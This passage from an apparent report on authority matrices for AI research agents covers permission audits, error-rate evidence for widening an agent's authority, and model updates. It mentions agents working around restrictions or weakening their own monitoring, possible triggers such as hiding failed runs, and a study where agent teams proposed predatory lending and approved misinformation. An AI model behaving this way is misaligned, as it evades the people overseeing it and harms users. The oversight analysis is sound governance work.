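A permission can also outlast the reasons for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that a formally valid authorisation can continue to permit spending after the assumptions behind it no longer hold. If the group raised an agent's limit because its model was reliable, the limit may not suit the next model, even if the matrix and the scheduler show the same number. Comparing the two won't reveal this, so the matrix should record why each limit was set.

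To find the other differences, the group can export the actual permissions from its scheduler, file storage, code repository and email system, and have a program compare them with the matrix. With 40 agents and 12 rows there are 480 combinations, but people need to look only at the mismatches. The log shows whether an agent has used a permission:

| In the matrix | In the software | In the log | What to do |
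|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Not used | Remove the permission |
| No | Yes | Used | Remove it, and examine what the agent did |
| Yes | No | Refusals | Correct the software, or remove the grant if it was a mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Not used | Ask whether the agent still needs it |

Suppose the test on hospital reports ended on Monday, but on Friday the storage system still lets the agent read them. The matrix allowed this access only until the test ended, so the permission has to be revoked. If the log shows that the agent opened 200 reports on Wednesday, the security lead also needs to find out why and where the contents went.

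An agent that lacks a permission it needs for its assigned work may look for a way around the restriction, and a hurried researcher may lend it a personal login with far wider access.

Comparing settings can miss indirect routes, such as a permitted program that can delete files, so the group should also test what agents can actually do. For the row on training runs, a test agent could request runs of 50, 51 and 501 GPU-hours. If enough hours remain in the totals, the scheduler should start the first, send the second to a researcher and refuse the third. The test agent should then try to start the 501-hour run from a program of its own and to delete a dummy dataset without approval. If either attempt succeeds, the agents have more authority than the matrix gives them, even if every setting matches.

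## Who maintains the matrix and what should make it change

These tests can show that the software matches the matrix, but the matrix may be out of date, for example because a new model now runs the agents. The matrix owner, who may be a person or an office, must notice this and have the power to change the outdated entry.

### How companies keep their matrices

The main evidence about human staff comes from a fall 2024 survey by EY and the Society for Corporate Governance. More than 200 of the society's members responded, including chief legal officers and corporate secretaries (*Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release*, 2025). *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 79% of their companies have a formal or written policy on delegated authority and another 11% have an informal one.

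The published summaries differ on who maintains the policy. Morrison writes that the legal department most commonly does, at 73% of the 147 companies that answered. EY writes that the same 73% manage the policy "centrally", with legal, finance and the board as its main custodians. If EY's wording is right, the legal department's share could be much smaller. Many respondents were also lawyers, so the survey may overrepresent companies where lawyers do this work. Both summaries suggest that a central office maintains most matrices, far from many of the people who use the limits.

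Morrison says that about 35% of companies give periodic training on changes to the policy, while EY says 40%. Most companies post the policy on an internal website, but employees may not check it unless they know it has changed. 36% of respondents named insufficient training as their top challenge, and others complained that updates take a long time.

Agents are easier to inform than people. The invented group can add a new limit to its scheduler and the prompts of all 40 agents within minutes. Its six researchers still need to be told, especially if they now have to approve requests that the software used to let through.

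### Yearly reviews and faster models

Models change too often for a yearly review, such as OIST's, to keep up. Anthropic's April study used Claude Opus 4.6 and its August study used Opus 4.8. By October, the top-scoring model in a new test of research skill was Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe that test in *TasteVal*. A model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs them on a single GPU. Each attempt is limited to 40 GPU-hours. On each of the eight tasks, the model is compared with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time gets a 2, and Opus 5.5 got 2.3.

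The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. If the recent pace continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of:

2^(12 ÷ 3) = 16

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the doubling time of 1.7 to 5 months, or anything from a fivefold to a more than hundredfold increase in a year. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months, or grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and shows no acceleration. Models' speed at reaching a given result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their best results.

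This affects any limit measured in GPU-hours. In the invented group's matrix, an agent may start runs of up to 50 GPU-hours without asking, and only a researcher may start a run of more than 500. If agents became 16 times as efficient, 50 GPU-hours would achieve what 800 did a year earlier. An agent could then start work without asking that only a researcher could have started before, even though nobody had changed the matrix. This is a problem if the limit exists so that a person looks at every substantial experiment before it starts, but not if it exists to control spending, because a GPU-hour still costs the same.

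Evidence from inside a developer also suggests a faster pace, though it is less precise. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration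 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

A review can also come too late. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it discussed the risks from such AI in a report in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. That judgement came 16 weeks after 15 July, and a research group that reviewed its matrix with a similar delay could be judging a model it no longer used.

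### Uneven progress across the rows

Switching to a better model doesn't justify giving it more authority in every row of the matrix. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the human experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A group could therefore let such a model design more runs while a researcher still interprets the results.

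Models also depend on a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the drops are consistent with the matrix, in which people set the measure before agents start work.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by having models judge which of two AI safety proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. Agreement with researchers is an imperfect standard, since they may share a mistaken view, but the result gives no reason to let agents choose the question.

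### Keeping a log beside the matrix

Smith and Erwin advise against charting a process that will soon change, because people would spend hours agreeing on a chart and then have to start again. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a matrix for AI agents. But a new model usually changes only how far the group can trust the agents in some of the rows, and leaves the decisions, the approvers and the accountable people in place.

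The group can therefore keep the matrix stable and record the part that changes in a separate log, as clinical research already does. ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, lets the investigator who leads a trial at a hospital delegate tasks. The investigator remains ultimately responsible and must supervise the people doing the tasks, make sure they are qualified, and ensure the delegations are recorded. The record should be more detailed for more important tasks. Hospitals usually keep it as a log with a line for each person, showing their tasks, start and end dates, and the investigator's signature. When a nurse leaves, the investigator closes the nurse's line and opens one for the replacement, without changing the trial's protocol.

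An agent's line would show the model and version, the row of the matrix, the current limit, the evidence for that limit and the names of the people who approved it. Agents running the same version can share a line. The person who supervises the work is responsible for keeping the clinical log current, a useful arrangement that the companies in EY's survey seem to lack.

The comparison with nurses is imperfect because their licences and training certificates are evidence of skills that change slowly, and a hospital rarely replaces its whole staff at once. Agents have no licences, and one update can replace every agent in a role, so the group has to produce its own evidence of each version's skills.

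### How an agent earns more authority

An agent can build up evidence by making decisions that people check. Suppose the example group had started with a stricter matrix, which required both a researcher and a reviewing agent to approve every edit to shared code. The group now wants to know when the reviewing agent can approve edits alone.

The researchers check n of the agent's approvals and find no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

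(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 clean approvals it is about 1%. How long the group needs to collect them depends on how often the decision comes up. Suppose its agents make 100 edits to shared code a day but ask to delete shared data only five times a week:

| Clean decisions | Upper bound on the error rate | Time for edits to shared code | Time for deletions |
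|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 day | 20 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days | 60 weeks |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 15 days | 300 weeks |

The acceptable error rate depends on the cost of a mistake. With the earlier figures, a researcher's four-minute check costs $10. If a bad edit costs $5,000, dropping the check saves money only if fewer than 0.2% of edits go wrong, since at that rate errors cost an average of $10 per edit. To show that the rate is that low, the group needs 1,500 clean approvals. Those checks cost $15,000, but the group had to do them anyway, and dropping the check afterward saves $1,000 a day.

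The agents would need almost six years to reach the same figure for deletions, and even a 1% bound would take 60 weeks, which is probably longer than a model will stay in use. But approving five deletions a week takes a researcher only 20 minutes, so the group loses little by never changing this row. Rows with a moderate number of decisions are more difficult. At 20 decisions a week, a group needs 15 weeks to collect 300, and it may replace the model soon afterwards.

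### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n rule holds only if the decisions the researchers call clean contain no mistakes. If the researchers notice only half of the mistakes, the bound doubles, and the group needs 600 decisions called clean to show an error rate below 1%. The group can estimate the share of mistakes the researchers notice from how many of the planted errors they catch when it tests them.

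The decisions also have to be independent. If an agent edits the same script ten times, all ten edits may succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, 300 edits made in groups of ten count as only 30 independent decisions, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. Spreading the work over many copies of one model doesn't help if they make the same mistakes.

The decisions the group checks before raising an agent's limit have to resemble the ones the agent will make later. If only 5% of edits are risky, 300 edits include about 15 risky ones. Even if the agent makes no mistakes on those 15, its error rate on risky edits could be as high as 18%. Likewise, 300 successful runs of 50 GPU-hours are weak evidence that a run of 500 will succeed. The group should raise a limit in steps and collect new evidence at each one.

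The Security Autonomy Matrix would give its firewall agent more authority after two quarters without an outage. If the agent made only ten changes in that time, its error rate could still be about 26%, which is a reason to count decisions instead of time.

A single error doesn't have to end the attempt. With one error among n decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the group would need to check about 475 decisions instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%. The group should decide how many decisions to check before it starts, because checking until the results look good gives an unreliable agent several chances to pass by luck.

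Once the reviewing agent approves edits alone, the group no longer learns whether the agent's approvals are right, so researchers should continue to check a random sample. If they check ten of the 100 daily edits, they will have another 300 checks after 30 days.

### Whether a new model inherits its predecessor's authority

There are good reasons to let a new model inherit the old one's limits. New models are usually better, and a group that starts from nothing every few months will spend much of its time checking agents that need little checking. It may also put off replacing a worse model to avoid that work.

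A model can be better on average but worse at something the group relies on. Opus 4.8 attempted all eight TasteVal tasks. Opus 5.5, which was far more efficient overall, refused one of them, as did Fable 5.1. A refusal is easy to notice, but a new model could start making a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to look for.

COSO, a committee of five American accounting, finance and auditing associations, publishes a framework for internal control, the checks a company uses to keep its operations and accounts reliable. In February 2026 it applied the framework to generative AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which recommends re-evaluating the risks before a significant change affects operations. Such changes include new models, training data, prompts, safety filters and connections to other systems. In one example, a company that retrains a model for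 monitoring expenses must test it side by side with the old version, and the reviewers and the person in charge of the control must both agree before it goes live. COSO doesn't say how many cases such a test needs.

The invented group could run a test like this on its log, which contains 1,500 edits with the researchers' verdicts. A new reviewing model can judge the same edits in an afternoon, and software can compare its answers with the researchers'. If they differ on 30 edits, people need to read only those 30. The new model could then start with its predecessor's authority after a day or two instead of 15 days.

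The test works less well if the working agents change too. A clean record may mean that the reviewing agent spots bad edits well, or that the working agents made hardly any. The record is therefore evidence only about that pair of models, and a new working model may make mistakes that the old one never made. The group should replace one model at a time and add deliberately bad edits to the test to see whether the reviewer catches them.

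Whether a limit should carry over also depends on the reason for it:

| Row | Reason for the limit | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run of up to 500 GPU-hours | Protects the budget | Keep the limit, unless the group raised it because of the old model's record |
| Change shared code or data | Rests on the agents' record | Require a researcher's approval again until the new model passes the test |
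| Read confidential data | The security lead judged one agent and one task | Ask the security lead again |
| Delete shared data | A researcher approves every case | Keep the approval, and tell the researcher about the new model |
| Choose a question | People decide | No change |

A log for the reviewing agents might then look like this, with invented dates and version names:

| Model | Authority over edits to shared code | Evidence | From | Until |
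|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | Approves together with a researcher | No record in this group | 2 March | 17 March |
| B4 | Approves alone | 1,500 edits checked, no errors | 17 March | 4 May, when B5 replaced it |
| B5 | Approves together with a researcher | Test in progress | 4 May | 6 May |
| B5 | Approves alone | Same 1,500 edits and 50 bad ones, no errors | 6 May | 4 August, or the next model |

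This procedure depends on knowing when the model changes. A vendor may update a rented model without any visible notice. COSO suggests contracts that require vendors to announce changes, or independent checks. In one of its cases, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts, and an update to the vendor's text-recognition software made the results worse. The team restored the old version within 24 hours of discovering the problem, but because it monitored results quarterly, the problem could have gone unnoticed for up to three months. A research group could give its agents the same 20 test requests every morning and investigate if the answers suddenly changed.

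### When to take authority away

Narrowing an agent's authority should require less evidence than widening it, because an overly tight limit wastes some time on reviews, while an overly loose one may lead to the loss of a dataset. Any researcher who suspects a problem should therefore be able to suspend an agent's authority at once. The research lead can review the case the next day and decide whether to restore the authority. A suspension doesn't change the matrix, so it doesn't need the approvals that a change would.

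The group should agree on some triggers in advance to avoid arguing about them during an incident. COSO recommends explicit triggers for retraining a system or returning to an earlier version. Its sales forecasting example requires action when the forecast misses actual sales by more than an agreed margin in two consecutive periods.

For an agent's decisions, the trigger can be a set number of errors in a sample. An agent with a true error rate of 1% will make three or more errors in 100 decisions about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time. If the group suspends the agent's authority at three errors, it will sometimes suspend a reliable agent by chance, which is acceptable here because a suspension does little harm.

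The group should suspend an agent the first time it does something like disable its monitoring, use somebody else's login or hide a failed run. The agent's error rate no longer matters much at that point, because the group can't trust the records used to calculate it. The suspension should cover every agent that runs on the same model until the group knows the cause, since the others may do the same in a similar situation.

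Limits also tend to rise gradually. COSO lists "threshold creep", which leads to too much automation, as a risk of automated bookkeeping. If the invented group raised its 50-hour limit by 10% a month, each increase would look harmless, but after a year an agent could start runs of up to 157 GPU-hours without approval. People who approve an increase should see the original limit and the evidence for it as well as last month's figure.

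### Who should own the matrix

Several people or offices could reasonably keep the matrix for a research group:

| Possible owner | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal department | Knows which commitments bind the company, and often keeps the matrix for human staff | Hears about a new model late, and can't easily judge whether an agent is good at research |
| Research lead | Sees the agents' work every day and can act quickly | Benefits from faster results, so may loosen limits too readily |
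| Security lead | Has no research deadline to meet, and understands access | Takes the blame for leaks but not for delays, so may keep limits too tight |
| Central AI office | Can test a new model once for many groups | Knows little about each group's work, and may have a long queue |
| Accountable person for each row | Knows the decision and bears its consequences | Sees only part of the matrix, so grants may conflict or add up to too much |

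COSO recommends that each AI system have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. This is a reason not to have the legal department maintain the matrix, since it would have to rely on the researchers' judgement whenever it changed a limit. COSO also recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review what it does. In its bookkeeping example, an AI agent may record a transaction automatically if its confidence is above a threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the evidence, and checks on a sample of transactions afterwards.

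The invented group's matrix follows both recommendations, since the research lead owns it but needs the security lead's approval for each change. Without that requirement, the research lead could act alone to relax the rules for most of the group's decisions. The accountable researchers can propose changes to their own rows because they are the first to notice when a limit causes trouble.

The arrangement is still weak where the security lead lacks the knowledge to assess a change. A security lead can judge whether an agent should read hospital reports, but not whether it can be trusted to interpret an experiment. The research lead of another group would be a better second approver for changes of the second kind, because that person understands the work and gains nothing from the result.

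The legal department and a central AI office can then each take on part of the job. The legal department could set outer limits for the whole company, for example that no agent may sign a contract or publish a trained model. These limits change slowly, so a yearly review is enough. The research lead could tighten the group's own limits at any time, but could not exceed the company's. A central office could run the common tests on each new model so that ten research groups don't each have to repeat them. Each group would still need to test the model on its own code and data.

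The workload is manageable if the group reviews only the rows a new model affects. In the invented group's matrix, working agents carry out work in five rows. Reviewing agents approve or carry out work in two, one of which is among those five. If testing a row took a researcher two hours, a new model for the working agents would require ten hours and a new model for the reviewing agents four. Four new versions of each in a year would take 56 hours, or about nine for each of the six researchers.

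### Agents that propose changes to their own authority

There are good reasons to let agents propose changes to the matrix. They are often well placed to notice that a limit is wrong. An agent whose runs keep needing 55 GPU-hours finds this out long before the next review, and it can search thousands of log entries for a pattern that a busy researcher would miss. COSO expects generative AI to help govern generative AI in this way, for example by comparing the outputs of several models.

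Agents should not be able to put changes to the matrix into effect. A limit restricts an agent only if the agent can't raise it. If an agent may start runs of up to 50 GPU-hours but can also edit that number, its real limit is whatever it decides to enter. This holds even for an honest agent with a good record, because it earned that record under the old limit. OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, which shows that an agent can exceed its authority without intending harm.

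The same applies to indirect changes. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the scheduler's policy, the log the group uses to calculate error rates, or the test a new model has to pass. It also shouldn't be able to approve another agent's proposal, since two agents could then raise each other's limits.

People should still decide changes to the matrix as agents improve. The person accountable for a row answers for its limit as well as for what the agents do within it. If an agent changed the limit, that person would be answering for a rule they had never agreed to. A reviewing agent that catches more dangerous commands than people do, as one did in Anthropic's test with professional testers, might also be the better judge of limits, which is a reason to ask for its opinion. Changes to the matrix are also rare enough for people to read each one properly, unlike the hundreds of requests a day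 that make human approval unreliable.

Even a mere proposal can give an agent influence, because people often adopt an agent's view, as Herdağdelen and colleagues found. An agent that asks for a higher limit could choose the evidence that supports it. The group can reduce this risk by having software fill in the facts from the log:

| Part of the proposal | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Row, current limit and requested limit | The agent |
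| Reason for the change, in one sentence | The agent |
| Number of requests, refusals and errors since the last change | Software, from the complete log |
| Original limit and all later increases | Software, from the complete log |
| Decision and reasons | Research lead and security lead |

The invented group's matrix marks agents only as informed (I) about changes to the table, so an agent would send a proposed change to the researcher it works for, who is consulted on such changes and can decide whether to pass it on. This also keeps 40 agents from flooding the research lead with requests.

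An agent can safely give up authority without asking. For example, an agent that has finished with the hospital reports can hand back its access early. A reviewing agent may also suspend a working agent's grant until a person looks at the case. But a working agent should not be able to suspend a reviewing agent, because that would remove the check on its own work.

### The control standards due in January 2027

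Some AI companies may soon have to show outsiders how they manage such changes. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of oversight, and the White House is considering making it binding. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing a White House statement, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that the companies have promised minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and will hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models.

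The standards could cover agents' authority in detail, or leave it to each company. They would apply to the companies that signed the accord, so an outside research group that only rents their models would have no direct duty. Its own auditors may still ask similar questions. Judging by COSO's guidance, they would want to see what the group evaluated, who approved a change and when the change took effect, with more detail where more is at stake.

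For the invented group, an auditor might ask why a reviewing agent could approve edits to shared code without a second reviewer on 20 March. The log records that the agent ran on model B4 and that researchers had checked 1,500 of its approvals without finding an error. If the log also lists the research lead and the security lead by name, the auditor can ask them whether they looked at the evidence before they signed.

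## What is known about whether such charts work

An auditor can check whether a group followed its matrix, but not whether the matrix made the research better or safer. Whether it did depends on three claims: people work better when their roles are clear, charts make roles clear, and both of these hold for teams that include AI agents. Researchers have studied role clarity for decades. They have studied charts much less, and have only recently begun to study how agent teams are organised.

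### Clear roles and job performance

Psychologists call uncertainty about what one's job requires "role ambiguity" and usually measure it with a questionnaire. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, combined results from 96 articles on role ambiguity and role conflict, in which people face incompatible demands. These are their figures for role ambiguity and job performance:

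| Measure of performance | Samples | People | Average correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective records | 9 | 1,330 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Ratings by others | 17 | 3,320 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Self-ratings | 11 | 1,312 | −0.24 | −0.37 |

A negative correlation means people with less clear roles performed worse. The last column adjusts for measurement error and for samples in which people's answers varied too little. Even after this adjustment, the result for objective records was compatible with no relationship.

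Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, repeated the 1985 analysis with more data and found a corrected correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. The correlation varied with the type of job and with who rated the performance. For role conflict and performance, they found a correlation of only −0.07.

A correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and performance is modest. If both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with clearer roles than the median also perform better than the median, compared with 50% by chance. The corrected correlation for objective records implies about 53%, and the corrected correlation for self-ratings implies about 62%.

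Later reviews also link role ambiguity to poorer performance. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees. Of seven sources of stress at work, role ambiguity was one of the two most strongly linked to poor performance. Studies that used the most common questionnaire found weaker links than those that used others, so the older averages may be somewhat too low.

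A 2026 review covers 515 studies from six decades. According to HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, it found role ambiguity more damaging than role conflict or overwork. People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* adds that role conflict had the closest link to burnout and plans to quit, while overwork had the closest link to poor health. One outlet says the studies covered nearly 800,000 people, and the other says nearly 80,000.

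### What causes what

Correlations can't establish HR Dive's report that role ambiguity was "the reason why productivity tanked". Nearly all the studies that Jackson and Schuler reviewed were surveys that measured ambiguity and performance at the same time, and at least three other explanations fit the same figures.

Good performance may lead employees to understand their roles better. Jackson and Schuler suggest that managers may show more consideration to employees who have done well, which tells those employees what the manager wants. A capable manager could also explain roles well and improve the team's work in other ways. People with more experience may know their roles better and do their jobs better, without one causing the other.

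Another problem with self-ratings is that the same person answers the questions about their role and their performance, so someone who is unhappy at work may give gloomy answers to both. This could explain why the correlation is three times as large for self-ratings as for the other measures.

An experiment avoids these problems by varying how clear people's roles are and measuring the effect on their work. But the few experiments that come close to testing charts have mostly measured how people feel about their roles.

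### Whether charting makes roles clearer

Written rules are associated with clearer roles. Across nine samples with 1,300 people, Jackson and Schuler found a corrected correlation of −0.49 between role ambiguity and formalisation (written rules and procedures for work), though results differed widely between studies. Rules can also increase role conflict among professionals, whose own norms may conflict with them. Researchers have strong norms about evidence and method, so a matrix that contradicts those norms could reduce role ambiguity but increase role conflict.

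One randomised experiment, *A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues, 1993), tested something close to charting in the business services division of a large university. Top managers first clarified each department's purpose. Supervisors then learned a method for clarifying roles with their subordinates one at a time. Workers were randomly assigned to have this discussion immediately or join a waiting list.

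The discussions appeared to reduce role ambiguity and dissatisfaction with supervisors. They had no effect on other kinds of strain, physical symptoms or time lost to illness. Role conflict fell in both groups, so its decline can't be attributed to the discussions.

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), which covers health and safety at work, cites this experiment as an application of responsibility charting. The experiment is good evidence that a structured conversation can make roles clearer. It doesn't separate the effect of the chart from that of the conversation, and Smith and Erwin already thought that much of a chart's value came from filling it in together.

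A longer trial had less clear results. Cedstrand, Augustsson and colleagues followed two regions of a Swedish construction company for two years (*Effects of a co-created occupational health intervention on stress*, 2022). One region clarified people's duties and introduced regular planning rounds on its building sites, while the other carried on as before. The company chose the first region because it had volunteered.

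Role clarity among first-line managers rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first region and by 0.2 in the second. A change of five points is large enough for a person to notice, but the difference between the regions was not statistically significant, either for these managers or for the whole workforce. Stress increased in both regions. Cedstrand and colleagues conclude that the programme helped role clarity, but their statistics are too weak to support that conclusion.

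The trial was also a weak test. It ran from December 2019 to December 2021, through the pandemic, and only 101 people in one region and 41 in the other answered all three surveys. The company rated its own clarification of duties at 3.55 out of 5 before the trial and 4 afterwards, so the programme hadn't changed practice much.

The evidence for RACI itself is closer to a testimonial. *Creating effective academic research teams* (Brower, Nicklas and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme at Wake Forest School of Medicine that taught research teams to use RACI charts and team charters, which set out a team's purpose and working rules. A survey of 42 researchers, along with eight interviews, showed a need for the programme, as teams reported trouble setting expectations and holding one another to deadlines.

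Brower and colleagues call the early impact of RACI "remarkable", based on feedback from two teams. The teams' project managers said the chart balanced workloads, prevented confusion and helped new members learn who did what. These benefits are plausible, but nobody compared the teams with others that had no chart. Brower and colleagues acknowledge the limits of self-assessment and planned to track teams' performance before and after adopting the tools.

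This evidence fits Kacianka and Pretschner's description of RACI as a practical tool without a sophisticated scientific literature. Surveys of authority matrices, such as EY's, count the companies that have one but can't show how those companies would do without it. Part of a matrix's value can be established without an experiment, since Dartmouth, for example, has to settle who may sign for the university whether or not this makes anyone work faster. It is still unknown whether the additional detail in a matrix improves decisions.

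### The case against charts

Critics say that charts slow decisions, involve too many people, and end up forgotten. McKinsey adds that RACI doesn't specify when people should give their input. A consulted expert may therefore object after the team has decided, which reopens the discussion. McKinsey also mentions that 80% of organisations struggle with decision-making, but this figure isn't evidence against RACI because it doesn't compare organisations that use the chart with those that don't.

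The most vivid examples of failure come from people who defend the method. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* reports that a manager compared decision rights to the positions a coach assigns to small children in a soccer match, because the players neither understand the plan nor remember it. At the medical technology company that Greer and colleagues advised, the chief executive was supposed to decide on a new senior post in a meeting with four colleagues. All 12 members of the executive team came, argued for 90 minutes and left without a decision.

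Greer and colleagues reply that the tools are sound and that people misuse them. They name four mistakes: teams assign roles before they have clear goals, one leader writes the chart alone, people disagree about what the letters mean, and the same people always decide. Their examples include the thousands of rows that nobody read and the 30 partners who split evenly over who has the final say.

After coaching, the medical technology company reportedly made faster and better decisions. But it had also shrunk its meetings, written a goal for each agenda item, prepared summaries in advance and begun giving people feedback on how they played their roles. Any of these changes could have helped without a chart. Greer and colleagues give no figures, and they earn part of their living by advising companies on such matters, as does McKinsey, which offers a rival tool.

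Another case from Greer and colleagues shows how hindsight can distort this kind of evidence. A senior partner at a venture capital firm overrode an associate who wanted to invest in a startup that was later worth more than a billion dollars. They argue that the associate should have made the decision, having studied the company most closely. The firm would need to know how the associate's other recommendations turned out before it could tell whether deferring to the person who has studied a company most closely makes money.

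### Testing whether misuse is to blame

The reply that failed charts were misused can be tested only if someone defines proper use beforehand, because otherwise any failure can be called misuse. One definition is avoiding the four mistakes: the team agrees on goals first, the people affected help fill in the chart, everyone has the same written definitions of the letters, and the accountable person varies with the decision. Observers who don't know how well a team is doing could then rate how closely it follows these rules.

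A company could test these charts by randomly assigning its teams to four groups. Teams in the first group receive no help, those in the second get a finished chart from their manager, and the members of each team in the third fill in a chart together. Teams in the fourth spend as long as those in the third discussing who should decide what, but don't make a chart. If the misuse explanation is right, the teams that made their own charts should do better than those that received one. If discussion alone works just as well, the chart adds nothing except perhaps a record for newcomers.

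The company should compare all the teams in each group, including those that ignored their instructions. Teams that follow instructions carefully probably work well anyway, so leaving out the others would make the charts look more effective than they are.

Misuse also counts against a tool if it is common. Suppose that a chart shortens decisions by 10% in teams that use it properly and lengthens them by 5% in teams that don't. If a third of the teams use it properly, the average effect is:

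(1/3 × 10%) − (2/3 × 5%) = 0

If only a fifth do, decisions take 2% longer on average. A company that can't provide the coaching might then do better without the chart, even if Greer and colleagues are right about how to use one.

Using agents could remove part of this difficulty. A group can put the same definitions in every agent's prompt and enforce the limits in software, so agents are less likely than executives to forget the table. The people who approve the agents' requests can still misuse it.

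### What happens in teams of agents

Research on human roles doesn't carry over directly to agents, which don't suffer from stress or look for another job, but an agent may still need to know what others expect of it. In an early study of why multi-agent systems fail, Cemri and colleagues (2025) traced the failures to poor specifications, coordination and checking of results. A chart is supposed to prevent the first two problems, though the models in that study are now old.

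Dividing work into roles can also cause harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Ten tasks went to an AI consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these resembled a case in which an American regulator had taken action against a company. The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several coding agents, who had to get one another's approval for their work. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, but the false articles attracted the most. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis,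 a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs low.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. In one example, where a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

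An AI model graded the consultancy's proposals against the principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the gap might have reflected a preference for cautious language. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. They also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

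The single agents had received a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion among them, so merely mentioning roles was not the problem. Shen and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that splitting up the work narrowed what each agent thought about. An agent that projected revenues or searched the web did its own part and left ethics to others. When some agents raised concerns, other agents ignored them and then stopped including them in emails.

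Approvals didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked the agent in charge of the ranking program to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. Simple measures based on review did not close the gap.

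The invented group could have the same problem, because it lets a reviewing agent approve changes to shared code. Using a different model for the reviewer may help it notice errors the working agent misses, but it doesn't give the reviewer more information about the project. The group should therefore show both agents the research question, the measure of success and the restrictions on data, even if their own rows in the chart concern only a few lines of code.

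### Whether the structure or the model matters more

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 versions of the consultancy. They varied its size from three to 16 agents, the mix of specialists and generalists, and who could email whom. Some versions had a hierarchy, some ran everything through a central agent, and others were flat or random. The structure made little difference. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores, while the share of agents told to ignore ethics had a clear effect.

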